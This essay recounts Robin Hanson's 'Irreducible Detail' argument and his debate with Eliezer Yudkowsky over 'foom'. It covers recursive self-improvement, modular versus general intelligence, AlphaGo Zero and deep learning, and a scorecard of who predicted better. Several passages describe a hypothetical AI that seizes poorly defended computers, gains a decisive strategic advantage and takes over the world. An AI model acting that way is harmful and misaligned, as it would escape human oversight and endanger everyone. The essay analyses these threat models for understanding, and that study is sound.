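# Robin Hanson's "Irreducible Detail" Argument Against AI Foom

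## Foom and the debate that led to the post

The economist Robin Hanson published *Irreducible Detail*, a short post, on his blog Overcoming Bias in July 2014, probably on the 31st. It gives his main reason for doubting that one artificial intelligence (AI) could improve itself quickly enough to overtake the rest of the world. Hanson suggested that intelligence may come mostly from a great many parts that take a lot of work to build, and that there may be no powerful general theory that would let its first discoverer skip that work. He had been arguing about this with Eliezer Yudkowsky for almost six years, and he wrote for readers who knew the debate.

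Hanson teaches economics at George Mason University. He previously spent nine years as an AI researcher, which partly shaped his views on how AI systems improve. Yudkowsky is an AI theorist who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley that works on the safety of advanced AI. Both wrote for the blog Overcoming Bias in 2008, and most of their dispute took place there, in posts and comments.

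### What "foom" means

The word "foom" roughly imitates the sound of a sudden burst. Yudkowsky used it in 2008 for a fast, local rise in one AI system's abilities that would leave it far smarter than anything else around. By "fast" he meant weeks or hours, where others might think of years or decades. By "local" he meant that the rise stays inside one project, which starts with a tiny share of the world's resources. Hanson describes the same scenario as a machine that is at first so weak that one person with ordinary tools can usually beat it, but within weeks is strong enough to take over the world easily. The rise comes from recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves itself and the improved version is better at making the next improvement.

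People who discuss foom often conflate three claims: machines may come to do nearly all mental work better than people, the world economy may grow much faster as a result, and one small project may outpace everyone else combined. Hanson accepted the first two and agreed that growth might be uneven, but he could not believe it would be so uneven that a single project would outgrow the world. His 2014 guess that software might need centuries to rival human abilities already looks much too slow, but that doesn't settle whether one project would get there alone. An Econlib writer agreed with him in 2013 that superintelligence, if it came, would come gradually and in many places, but was surprised that he found it plausible at all.

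It matters a great deal whether a takeoff is local, with one system outgrowing all the others. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a later essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, contrasts gradual progress with a sudden foom. If progress is gradual, people have time to test AIs slightly below human level and to involve governments, but the outcome depends on the usual competition among many actors, and nobody can steer it. A sudden foom would come with little warning, and everyone would have to hope that the one winning system had decent values, which is why Yudkowsky spent so much effort on what he called Friendly AI.

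### Yudkowsky's case in 2008

Yudkowsky set out his reasons in *Hard Takeoff*, a post of 2 December 2008. He argued that steady natural selection had improved our ancestors' brains at a roughly constant or somewhat increasing rate. Human brains then hardly changed, but they worked with a growing stock of knowledge, and the returns were very roughly exponential. In neither case did the product redesign the process that produced it, but an AI that rewrote its own ways of thinking would do so.

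Yudkowsky compared this to a bond. If the owner spends the interest, the total return y grows in proportion to time, y = m·t. If the owner uses the interest to buy more bonds, y grows at a rate proportional to its current size, dy/dt = m·y, which gives the exponential y = e^(m·t). Yudkowsky did not expect an AI to follow this equation exactly, but he thought that when a whole chain of causes feeds back into itself, it should either peter out, because improvements stop yielding further improvements, or run away. For growth to stay at a pace people could follow, returns would have to diminish at just the right rate, which he considered a very small target, a "keyhole".

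The equation does not establish that takeoff would be fast. A commenter pointed out that m can take any value and that the mathematics sets no boundary between fast and slow. If m is 0.046 a year, y doubles every fifteen years, about the same as Hanson's 2014 estimate for the world economy, but if m is 0.046 an hour, y doubles every fifteen hours. Another reader asked how Yudkowsky could decline to predict the trajectory and still rule out a takeoff of six months. Yudkowsky answered that one can estimate how small a target is without knowing where an asteroid will go. He argued that human timescales cover only a small part of the range of possible speeds, so an AI would probably be either too slow to matter or too fast to follow. This argument works only if the AI's speed does not depend on human speed. A reader replied that it does, because people carry out the early work of improving an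 AI, possibly for many years, and the AI still needs the human economy to make its parts afterwards.

Besides recursion, Yudkowsky expected a few deep insights into how minds work to matter a lot. He used chess as an example. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, searched through raw sequences of moves. Programs of that kind usually need exponentially more time to raise their ratings steadily, whereas people seem to improve steadily with steady study. Yudkowsky thought this was because Kasparov searched the regularities of the game, and that anyone who understands a problem's regularities can skip most of the search. He argued that evolution had improved brains by blindly trying local changes, so a designer who understood minds should do much better. He expected a sharp jump once an AI could do AI theory as human researchers do, well enough to rewrite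 the field's standard textbook.

Yudkowsky used human evolution as evidence that a small change in design can have a huge effect. By his figure, humans and chimpanzees share 95 per cent of their DNA, and the gross anatomy of their brains has not diverged much. A human brain is about three times as large as that of a standard primate of our size, with a prefrontal cortex six times as large, yet nobody would expect a handful of chimpanzees to replace one human. He suggested that general intelligence may have a threshold, and that a mind that crosses it becomes far more powerful after a few last adjustments. He rightly called this only a light suggestion. The two lineages have been apart long enough for many complex adaptations to evolve, so the gap could as easily be the sum of a long series of changes, which would fit Hanson's view better than Yudkowsky's.

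More hardware could make the rise steeper. Hominid brains took around five million years to grow fivefold, but a successful AI might spread onto five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes, by renting it or by seizing poorly defended computers. Even if ten thousand times the computing power made the AI only ten times faster at improving itself, every later improvement would run on the larger base and be more likely to lead to others. Yudkowsky compared this to a pile of uranium, which can go critical when someone simply adds more uranium.

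*Hard Takeoff* is mostly about how fast an AI's capabilities would rise. Hanson cared about why that rise should stay inside one project, a question Yudkowsky left for another post.

### Hanson's case in 2008

Hanson approached foom as a question about innovation. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), which collects his exchange with Yudkowsky, opens with posts about an imaginary company called UberTool. The company plans to use its tools to improve its tools, keep the main improvements to itself, and continue until it can suddenly enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that UberTool had even a tiny chance of succeeding.

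The nearest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools that would rapidly improve one another. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Few people have foreseen a technology's future so clearly, but this foresight did not let the team take over anything. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson doubted that even visiting the future to look at modern software would have helped them much, because effective tools also need "thousands of small insights that usually accumulate from a large community" of builders and users.

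One failure cannot show that every such project must fail. Yudkowsky argued that Engelbart's failed because its output did not feed directly enough into its own input. The mouse, for example, did not change the brains of the people who would design the next mouse.

A few days later Hanson listed the conditions under which the best competitor pulls far ahead of the others. One was "lumpy design", where quality depends more on a few crucial choices than on many small ones. Leaks of information make a large lead less likely, since rivals copy what they learn. He observed that our form of life seems to have eliminated every other on Earth, but that farming and industry spread with much less inequality among competitors, mainly because information had begun to leak more easily. Yudkowsky accepted every factor on the list and added some of his own. The two men therefore largely agreed about what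 would produce a runaway winner, but disagreed about whether AI would meet those conditions. Whoever is first to have the key insights may keep the lead if minds improve through a few large ones, but a small team is unlikely to have all the insights if improvement takes thousands of small ones.

Hanson and Yudkowsky both found support in the work of the computer scientist Douglas Lenat. In the 1980s Lenat wrote Eurisko, a program that worked by rules of thumb and could revise those rules. It became famous for winning tournaments of a war game with tactics human players had not considered, but then it stopped making progress, as an earlier program of his had. Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that Eurisko might still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI ever built, but he thought it lacked insight, the abstract knowledge that lets people move quickly through a large space of possibilities. Lenat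 himself had concluded that AI programs learned slowly because they had so little knowledge. In 1984 he started Cyc, a project to enter common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand until the system had enough to read, ask questions and learn for itself.

In "I Heart CYC", a post of 1 December 2008, Hanson sided with Lenat on how much architecture matters relative to content. Architecture is the overall design that organises a system's parts, and content is the knowledge and skills the system holds. In 1993 Lenat and a colleague, R. V. Guha, had described content as the bottleneck. They wrote that a builder could get only so far by fiddling with "empty AIR", their abbreviation for architecture, implementation and representation, and they changed Cyc's own design only when some new piece of knowledge would not fit into it. Hanson found this reasonable and applied it to foom, arguing that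 an AI gains less from redesigning its own architecture if architecture matters less than people think.

Hanson conceded that Cyc seemed to hold only a small fraction of common sense and gave little cause for optimism about human-level AI any time soon. But he expected AIs to be able to use Cyc's tidy entries well before they could use ordinary human writing. A commenter questioned this, and language models that learned from raw text later proved the commenter right.

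That mistake hurts Hanson's larger point less than it may seem to, because content can matter most even if nobody writes it by hand. A reader of *Hard Takeoff*, signing as luzr, saw this in 2008, guessing that a working AI would consist of a fairly small program, already well tuned by its makers, and a vast mass of learned numbers. Such an AI would hold a great deal of content and would gain little by rewriting its own code, though luzr allowed that it might still build a better successor. Hanson would have liked the small role this gives to clever redesign, but Yudkowsky could have answered that a simple procedure that learns nearly everything is just the sort of insight he had in mind.

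### From the blog to *Superintelligence*

The exchange of posts took place mostly in November and December 2008. In June 2011 Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in person at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm, and the audience voted before and after. Hanson went from five votes behind to one ahead, according to one reader's tally in *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong. But twenty people dropped out between the votes, so the swing does not necessarily mean that anyone changed their mind.

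MIRI published the book in 2013. Along with the posts, it contains a transcript of the Jane Street debate, a summary by Kaj Sotala, and "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics", a technical report in which Yudkowsky tried to frame the question of returns on self-improvement in more economic terms. The LessWrong Wiki's index to the whole exchange, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, also includes later material, beginning with Hanson's 2014 post responding to Nick Bostrom.

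Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, had published *Superintelligence* on 3 July of that year. In it he drew the takeoff as a curve of one system's ability over time, with marks along the way. The human baseline is the effective ability of a representative adult with the information sources and technological aids normal in developed countries. At the crossover, the system's own actions, rather than its makers' work, become the main cause of its further improvement. The civilisation baseline is the combined intellectual ability of all humanity, which Bostrom fixed at its present level.

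Both baselines on the graph are flat. Hanson took this to mean that the project does not share its innovations with the rest of the world, and that the tools available to everyone else improve little while the curve rises past the baselines.

Bostrom called a takeoff fast if it lasted minutes, hours or days, moderate if it lasted months or years, and slow if it lasted decades or centuries. He thought a fast or moderate takeoff was more likely than a slow one. He also expected one project to go through the transition alone and gain a decisive strategic advantage, unless the projects had collaborated extensively beforehand. The likely result was a singleton, his term for one power that rules the world. This was the local claim again, now made in a careful book by an academic philosopher, and Hanson complained that hardly any reviewer had questioned it.

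Hanson answered twice that summer. In "I Still Don't Get Foom", he asked what could let one small project innovate so much faster than everyone else put together. In "Irreducible Detail", he discussed what intelligence is made of.

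## The argument of the post, step by step

*Irreducible Detail* is mostly about prediction, and turns to intelligence only near the end. Hanson observed that even all our best theories together rarely give exact predictions of the things we care about, and that modellers put whatever is left over into a term called noise. Since people once lacked every theory they now have, it can seem that future theories might remove the noise altogether. Hanson doubted this, because in several fields the best current theories imply that some of the noise will stay. His argument from there has five steps:

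1. In many fields, our best theories imply that nobody can usually predict the details cheaply. This limits how powerful any future theory that is both simple and general could be.
2. Intelligence looks similar. Brains and ordinary software are smart mainly because they contain many powerful modules, none of them fully general, and brains use many modules on each task.
3. The architecture that organises the modules can make some difference, but mostly a small one compared with having more and better modules.
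4. Where software firms compete, most ways of improving modules or finding new ones cost more than they would earn.
5. If most of the value in intelligence comes from accumulating many expensive parts, there "may well be" no powerful general theory that would revolutionise AI and give its first discoverer an overwhelming advantage.

Hanson hedged nearly every step with "mainly", "mostly", "most" or "usually", and the last step is a conditional that contains another hedge. In an essay for the website Edge, the evolutionary psychologist John Tooby (2015) similarly described intelligence as growing as different programs accumulate, but he went much further, writing that "there can be no master algorithm for general intelligence". Hanson claimed only that there may not be one. The hedges make his argument easier to believe but also weaker, because a foom needs only one exceptional discovery,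 and a claim about most improvements doesn't rule one out.

### What limits prediction in the five examples

Thermodynamics gives the firmest limit of the five. A physicist can predict the pressure of a gas but not the path of each molecule, and finding out about the molecules takes energy. James Clerk Maxwell imagined a demon that measures and sorts molecules, seemingly lowering the gas's entropy without using energy. *Temperature as Joules per Bit* (2024) recounts how Rolf Landauer identified the step that requires energy in 1961. The demon must eventually erase its records, and erasing one bit releases at least kT ln 2 of energy as heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature.

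Sagawa and Ueda (2008) showed in *Minimal Energy Cost of Thermodynamic Information Processing* that a clever design can shift the required energy between measuring and erasing but cannot eliminate it. They modelled a memory as a particle in a box with two compartments. If the compartments are equal, measuring takes no energy and erasing a bit takes kT ln 2. If one compartment is four times as large as the other, erasing takes no energy and measuring takes kT ln 2. Together, the two steps always take at least kT times the information gained. At room temperature that is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit, so even one bit about each molecule in a litre of air would take around 70 joules, and an exact forecast would need far more bits. If thermodynamics is right, no future theory will lower this minimum.

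In finance, the limit comes from competition. Anyone who could often predict the returns of particular assets would make a fortune, so Hanson reasoned that few people can have this ability and that acquiring it must usually cost more than it earns. Recent tests with AI mostly fit this. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (Dehkordi, Parvini and colleagues, 2026) gave language models the morning's news about large American companies, with the names masked, and measured how well the models' readings correlated with each day's share price moves. For three commercial models, the correlation was 0.074 to 0.077 with the overnight move, up to the opening price, but about zero with the move after the open, which a reader of the news could still have traded on. The researchers' own model had a correlation of 0.065 with the whole day's move in late 2025, but only 0.020 on 2026 data that they had kept sealed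 until their plan was final.

*Autonomous Market Intelligence* (2026) provides some evidence on the other side, reporting that an AI agent earned statistically significant abnormal returns at daily frequency. Hanson allowed that a few people might have such an ability, so this result is compatible with what he wrote. It would count against him if the agent kept earning these returns once many traders were running it, but the record of earlier methods suggests that it would not. The same paper cites McLean and Pontiff's finding that the returns from a trading pattern shrink after academics publish it, because investors start to trade on it.

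Hanson argues that there are so many possible codes, and so many ways to attack them, that code breakers need to know a lot of specific things about particular codes. People also choose codes that they expect would take too many resources to break, and they are usually right. Hanson concluded that there did not seem to be any general way to break all codes, which is reasonable but unproven.

Hanson's argument about innovation resembles the one about finance. Economists can predict many features of growth, but someone who knew the details of a future invention could often profit from it privately and would bring it into use sooner. If a theory that took little effort to apply could predict most inventions well ahead of time, people would already be using it and many of those inventions would already exist. Describing an invention in enough detail to build it is also a large part of inventing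 it.

Ecosystems are hard to predict for a different reason, since nobody gets rich by forecasting them. Natural selection and genetics explain some of the broad ways in which ecosystems vary with their environments. But many details of a species are fitted to details of other species, as a flower's shape is to the insect that pollinates it, so an ecologist has to know one to predict the other. Hanson wrote that most ecologists strongly suspect this.

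### Fixed limits and moving limits

A commenter objected that these examples mix two kinds of limit. Some systems have a constant, inherent limit on how well anyone can predict them. Others are "red queen" systems, named after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who must keep running to stay in the same place. In these, a new theory changes the system itself, making it as unpredictable as before.

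Thermodynamics clearly has a fixed limit, because molecules don't change their behavior in response to physicists' theories. Finance is the clearest red queen. *How low-cost AI universal approximators reshape market efficiency* (2025) describes Timmermann and Granger's definition of an efficient market, which is relative to the forecasting models traders are using at the time. By that definition, a market can be efficient with respect to every current model and still be exploitable with a new one, until enough traders adopt it. Cryptography works in much the same way, because people replace codes that others have learned to break. Innovation is partly like this too, because predicting an invention tends to bring it about, and later inventions still have to be predicted. Ecosystems fit the distinction less well, because species adapt to one another but not to ecologists' theories.

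The distinction matters for foom because a moving limit does not restrain the first person with a new theory. A trader who finds a better model can profit from it until competition adjusts prices. In the foom scenario, one project makes the discovery first, and a temporary advantage might be enough if the project could use it to take over the world in weeks. Hanson's argument therefore needs to cover a method that only one project has, but the examples from finance and cryptography support a claim only about widely shared methods.

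Intelligence does not seem to be a red queen system for most tasks. Photographs of cats do not get harder to recognise, or bridges harder to design, when someone builds a better system for the task. Opponents do respond in war, trading and computer security. Rival firms can also compete away the profit from a better module, but the module still works as well as it did. Any limit on how much a general theory could improve intelligence would therefore mostly have to be fixed. Hanson did not offer anything comparable to the second law of thermodynamics to establish such a limit.

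The nearest thing is a theorem about prediction. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Shane Legg asked whether a short program could learn to predict every sequence of ones and zeros up to some high level of complexity. He measured a sequence's complexity by the length of the shortest program that generates it, and counted a predictor as having learned a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. For any predictor, one can write a program that runs the predictor and always outputs the opposite of the digit it predicts. The predictor is then wrong every time, on a sequence hardly more complex than itself. So a predictor that can learn every sequence of complexity up to n must have a complexity of at least about n, even with unlimited data and computing time.

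This is close to what Hanson wanted, because it shows that a very powerful universal predictor cannot be simple. But it applies only to predictors that must handle every sequence, including those built to defeat them. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) that real data are very different, because they contain a lot of simple structure, much of it shared across subjects. The researchers took tables of data on topics such as flight delays and advertising clicks, rearranged them as images, and gave them to networks designed for computer vision. The tables had no spatial structure, but the networks still learned patterns that provably carried over to new cases.

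Hanson came close to this point himself when he wrote that the brain's modules often work well in our universe, though they would not in all possible universes. The same could be true of a single general learner, which would have to work only in our universe. So a mind may not need thousands of separate methods, even if no method is perfectly general. Whether it does depends on how brains and AI systems work.

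### Predicting details and building parts

There is a larger gap between the first step of the argument and the last. The five examples are about whether people can easily predict details, but the conclusion is about whether they can easily build useful parts. These are different abilities, and people often build things they could not have predicted.

A simple, general procedure can produce detail that is irreducible in Hanson's sense, meaning that no short theory can replace it. Natural selection is such a procedure, and it produced the octopus eye, which no ecologist could have derived from a general theory. An AI project might likewise use a procedure that acquires thousands of skills without anyone working out in advance what each of them contains.

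Legg gives a mathematical example of the same thing, in which a very long random string of digits repeats forever. The sequence can be as complex as one likes, because no short program can produce the random string. But a simple predictor can learn it by detecting the repetition and then copying the earlier digits. The predictor gets all the detail from the data, so its maker doesn't need to know any of it.

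Hanson could reply, with good reason, that acquiring detail still takes resources. Natural selection took an extremely long time, and Legg's predictors have unlimited data and time, which no real project has. But this reply shifts the argument from what a theory can predict to the resources a procedure needs, and the examples from thermodynamics and finance provide little evidence about that. Innovation is the most relevant of the five examples, because knowing the exact design of a better module is nearly the same as having it. Even there, Hanson's reasoning shows only that nobody has an efficient general method now, since people would already be using it, and leaves open whether someone will find one.

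Hanson made the comparison more directly in his 2016 book *The Age of Em*, which is about a future economy of emulated human brains. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, quotes a passage in which Hanson likened brains to ecosystems, bacteria, cities and economies, all very complex systems in which architecture matters less than "a mass of capable detail". The comparison plausibly describes what capable systems contain, but it leaves open how fast an AI could accumulate its own detail, because cities and ecosystems accumulated theirs through very different processes and at very different speeds.

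### How much one improvement can do

Hanson's conclusion needs a further assumption, that improvements to different modules are mostly separate. An invented example, which is not Hanson's, makes this easier to see. Suppose that a task uses 1,000 modules, one after another, and spends the same amount of time in each. A project finds a way to make 50 of them ten times faster. Those 50 used to take 5 per cent of the time and now take 0.5 per cent, so the speed of the whole task rises by a factor of

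1 / (0.95 + 0.005) ≈ 1.047,

or about 4.7 per cent. Even if the 50 modules took no time at all, the gain would be only about 5.3 per cent. But if the project finds a method that makes all 1,000 modules ten times faster, the whole task becomes ten times faster. Both projects start with the same thousand modules, and the only difference is how many of them one discovery improves.

Hanson expected discoveries to be narrow. In notes of a conversation with him, the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy (2016) recorded his view that intelligence is probably fragmented like the world's industries. Google's software advances gave it a large advantage in its own industry, but the gain was small compared with the world economy and did not let Google outcompete firms in every other industry. If cognitive skills are like industries, a project that makes a brilliant discovery about one skill will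 still be ordinary at the rest.

The example also depends on the modules being equally important. If the 50 modules took up half the time instead of a twentieth, making them ten times faster would make the whole task about 1.8 times as fast. One project could therefore gain substantially by improving a few bottlenecks, even if every improvement were separate, but the gain would be far smaller than a foom.

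A broad method may leave some modules untouched. If it made 900 of 1,000 modules instantaneous and did nothing for the rest, the task would become ten times faster and then stop improving until someone sped up the other 100. Hanson made a similar point about the brain in 2016, in an email exchange that appears in Smigrodzki (2016), *sciam blog article*. Rafal Smigrodzki had argued that the cortex probably runs one fairly uniform algorithm. Hanson answered that even if much of the brain is simple, a small complex remainder might take a long time to replace.

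Smigrodzki replied that the remainder doesn't matter for AI. He wrote that the complicated older parts of the brain are there to do things like manage the gut, which an AI doesn't have. He seems right about the gut, but it is less clear that an AI could so easily leave out everything else outside the cortex. In the invented example, dropping 100 modules helps only if the task can be done without them.

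## Many specialised modules or one general learner

Hanson's description of the brain resembles a view that Leda Cosmides and John Tooby popularised in evolutionary psychology. They held that natural selection built many separate mental programs, each for a problem our ancestors faced, such as recognising faces, finding food or watching for predators. On this view, general learning happens only inside a few of those programs, if at all.

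Some of the evidence for evolved modules is anatomical. About a century ago, Korbinian Brodmann divided the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, into distinct areas, which have nearly the same locations and the same functions in almost everyone. A LessWrong reader supported Hanson's post with behavioural evidence from the Wason selection task, in which people choose which cards to turn over to check a rule such as "every card with a vowel has an even number on the back". Most choose wrongly, but they do much better when the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be an adult, although the logic is identical. If people had one good general reasoner, the two versions should be about equally hard.

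Another commenter in the same discussion agreed that adult brains consist of many specialised modules, but said that one very general learning system produces them. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, an essay on LessWrong, argues for this view. It proposes that genes supply the machinery for learning and reward, a rough initial layout and a small library of simple circuits, and that people learn all their significant mental skills.

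The essay's best evidence is an experiment, published in 2000, in which Sharma and colleagues rerouted the nerves from ferrets' eyes to the part of the cortex that normally handles sound. That area developed features typical of visual cortex, and the ferrets could see with it, though not as well as with normal visual cortex. Some blind people have learned to find their way by clicking their tongues and listening to the echoes, and brain scans show that they process the echoes largely in areas that sighted people use for vision. Another argument in the essay is that genes could specify every connection in a brain of a thousand neurons, but the genome is too small to specify the around 100 trillion connections in a human brain, so it can only give general rules for growing large modules.

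These findings offer another explanation for Brodmann's map. Areas of the cortex may end up in the same places because the same nerves bring them the same kinds of signal. But the ferret experiment concerns only the cortex, and the essay describes the innate learning and reward machinery as somewhat complicated. An AI designer may still have to find a substitute for that machinery, which was Hanson's worry about the small, complex remainder of the brain.

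Smigrodzki thought that designers could find substitutes far faster than biologists could work out the original. Altering a mouse's genes and observing the effect takes six months to two years, whereas a programmer may see the first results of a code change within five minutes. This is a good reason not to judge the difficulty of AI by that of neuroscience, although testing a large modern model takes far longer than five minutes.

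If the general-learner view is right, Hanson's description of the brain can still be accurate, because his post did not depend on where the modules come from. But building them would probably take less work, since someone who found the learning system would not need to design each module separately. The commenter who made this objection still agreed with Hanson that AI advances through many mostly independent gains, and found his economic analysis of takeoff fairly sound. The two views are compatible because engineers can improve a general learner through many separate changes to its training method, data and hardware.

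Hanson wrote that brains use many modules for each task, so his modules should not be equated with whole professions. A critic on LessWrong argued in 2017 that humans never evolved separate modules for physics, chemistry and computer science, and that an AI would therefore probably acquire all such abilities at about the same time. A defender of the many-modules view compared the mind to a toolbox, which has no special tool for building wardrobes but has a saw and a screwdriver, both useful for many other jobs.

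So one person's ability to learn chemistry or law doesn't tell us whether the mind is modular. A toolbox shared across professions also supports Hanson's case against sudden progress less than a separate module for each profession would. If a hundred jobs need the same missing tool, supplying it improves performance in all of them at once.

### AlphaGo Zero

The dispute became more concrete in October 2017, when Google's AI laboratory DeepMind published a new program for the board game Go. Earlier versions of AlphaGo had learned from human games and used some board features that engineers had chosen by hand. They had one neural network to suggest moves and another to judge positions, and they also played out fast, random games to estimate who would win. As Silver and Hassabis (2017) explain in *AlphaGo Zero*, the new version started from random play, saw only the stones on the board, and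 used a single network to suggest moves and judge positions, without playing out random games.

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe how it learned. For each position, the network produces a set of move probabilities p and an estimate v of who will win. A search then looks ahead from that position, guided by the network, and arrives at better move probabilities π. The program plays the game to the end in this way and records the winner, z. Training then adjusts the network's parameters θ, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce

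l = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖².

The first term penalises a wrong forecast of the winner, the second penalises move probabilities that differ from the search's, and the third discourages very large parameters. The improved network makes the next search stronger, which gives the network better games to learn from.

After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the version that had trained for months and beaten the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0, using 4 of Google's AI chips while AlphaGo Lee used 48. A larger version trained for 40 days on 29 million games and beat AlphaGo Master, until then the strongest Go program, by 89 games to 11.

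Yudkowsky had not predicted this, but in MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017) he counted it as evidence for his side. He understood Hanson to be relying on accumulated content, such as centuries of human Go knowledge, as a barrier to rapid gains, and DeepMind had discarded that knowledge and built a better player. DeepMind had also not needed specialised parts from other companies. In about two years, computer Go had gone from never seriously threatening a professional to playing far better than any human, without any AI redesigning itself. Yudkowsky acknowledged that Go is a closed system in which a program can learn by playing itself, but pointed out that people had still needed centuries to learn to play it well.

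Hanson replied that computer science already had many simple, general tools that beat people at particular tasks. Computers sort lists and fit straight lines to data far better than people can by hand. He saw AlphaGo Zero as one more such tool and doubted that it was anywhere near the last one needed. In his experience of software, people solve most problems with complex combinations of simple tools, and the main difficulty is managing the complexity. He conceded that neither view could easily be proven wrong.

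One reader objected that AlphaGo Zero had replaced a complicated combination of tools with a simpler one, rather than just adding another tool. This seems right, and DeepMind's measurements support it. The researchers trained four networks on the same games. Changing to a newer type of network raised the program's playing strength by over 600 Elo points, and merging its two networks into one added around 600 more. By the usual Elo formula, a player 600 points ahead should score about 97 per cent.

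Human knowledge made less difference. AlphaGo Master used the new algorithm and architecture but kept the human games and hand-made features. Silver and colleagues rated it at 4,858 Elo, against 3,739 for AlphaGo Lee and 5,185 for the fully trained AlphaGo Zero. Most of the improvement from AlphaGo Lee to AlphaGo Zero was therefore achieved with the human games and features still in use.

This counts against the claim that architecture usually matters little. In his 2017 reply, Hanson allowed that architecture can matter a lot in a simple tool and limited his claim to large systems that combine many tools. That narrower claim is more plausible, and results from one game cannot refute it. Even in Go, the network depended on search. Without it, the network's rating fell from 5,185 to 3,055, below that of the first AlphaGo version to beat a professional.

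A reader who leaned towards Hanson suggested they would change their mind if scientists came to agree that the brain is simple and uniform after all, or if there were a long record of AI systems becoming more capable without becoming more complex. AlphaGo Zero added only one data point to that record, but language models have since added many more.

### Detail that one program can learn

In deep learning, engineers write a program that repeatedly adjusts a large neural network until its outputs fit the data. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters, but a minimal program for training a model of that design takes only a few hundred lines of code on top of standard software libraries. The model learns a good deal about French grammar and the plot of *Hamlet* from text, without programmers writing either into the code.

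The main objection to Hanson's argument is that deep learning, like natural selection, is a fairly simple procedure that produces irreducible detail. *Irreducible Detail* argues that because an intelligent system has many parts, accumulating them takes a lot of work. This inference is much weaker if a single training run can produce thousands of parts together. AlphaGo Zero did this on a small scale when it rediscovered standard corner sequences that professionals use and later came to choose previously unknown variations over them.

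A defender of Hanson can answer that someone still had to produce the detail. AlphaGo Zero could generate its own data because a computer can play Go millions of times and determine who won each game. Language models learn largely from the enormous amount of text that people have already written. DeepMind's program for StarCraft II, a video game that hides part of the map from each player, also began by learning from human games. On this account, deep learning has made it easy to copy accumulated content but has not shown that an AI can do without it.

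I find this answer persuasive about content, but it doesn't rescue the expense of each separate module.

Any laboratory can use the training text, and the same training program learns from both legal documents and chemistry papers. The remaining costs are mostly for data, computing power and the engineering of large training runs, and they apply to the system as a whole.

### Who predicted better

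In 2023 a reviewer on LessWrong went back through the debate and asked, for each disagreement, whose followers the following years would have surprised more. The calls were as follows:

| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Reviewer's call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was Cyc's hand-entered knowledge a promising route to AI? | No | Yes | Yudkowsky |
| Which would come first, AI or emulated brains? | AI | Emulations, by a small margin | Yudkowsky, slightly |
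| Could different AIs easily share what they had learned? | No | Yes, as designs converged | Hanson |
| Would an improvement to one AI carry over to others? | Rarely | Yes | Hanson |
| How much would computing power matter? | Much less than algorithms | A great deal | Hanson |
| Would AI need the knowledge people had accumulated? | Little of it, with the right architecture | Yes | Unclear |
| Would progress take a few big insights or many small ones? | A few, perhaps ten | Many | Unclear |

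The reviewer concluded that Hanson had probably done a little better, in large part because of what each had said about computing power. Yudkowsky had guessed in 2008 that a roughly human-level mind could run on a desktop computer of the time, or perhaps even one from 1996. Hanson thought that AI succeeded when hardware became cheap enough to run old methods with more computation. That fairly describes how deep learning took off in 2012, when researchers used graphics chips to train a much larger image-recognition network than before.

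Several commenters disagreed with the scoring. One thought the reviewer had made Hanson's view sound too compatible with deep learning, since Hanson's praise for Cyc suggests he expected people to engineer many skills by hand. Commenters also argued that Yudkowsky should get the point about sharing, because laboratories mostly train new models from scratch and reuse little of the old ones. They argued that Hanson should get the point about human knowledge, because the most useful systems rely heavily on imitating people.

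The reviewer and a commenter also disagreed about why GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, was better than GPT-3. The reviewer cited OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who had attributed the improvement to hundreds of small things. The commenter replied that the main difference seemed to be far more computing power, plus the engineering needed to use it, and guessed that there would turn out to be between zero and two new ideas.

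Yudkowsky concluded that reality was even further from Hanson's position than he had been. In 2021 he wrote that deep learning had scaled and generalised much faster and earlier than he had argued in the debate. He was unpleasantly surprised by how little architectural complexity a system needed before it began to generalise. He also recalled telling Hanson that humans have a visual cortex but no "Car Design Cortex", though the reviewer could not find this argument in the collected debate.

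Yudkowsky's surprise also counts against part of his 2008 case. He had expected rapid gains to come from deep insight and from an AI improving itself, but much of the progress came from people running fairly simple methods on more hardware. He accepted that this made it more plausible that AI could spend some time at interesting levels of ability below superintelligence.

Much of the disagreement over who was right goes away once the design of an AI is separated from the process of developing it. Yudkowsky was closer on the design, since a fairly simple architecture turned out to learn a very wide range of skills, but the improvements came from many people in many places, which is closer to Hanson's view of the process. *Irreducible Detail* conflates these two questions. It suggests that a mind with many parts leaves little room for a powerful general method, and deep learning is a strong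 counterexample.

### General models and specialist work

Protein design offers a more recent test, because biologists have built specialised AI models for it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published in November 2026, reports that the company's general models can design protein structures and sequences using reasoning and code. In one example, a model proposed ways two proteins might fit together, then wrote and ran programs to explore suitable shapes.

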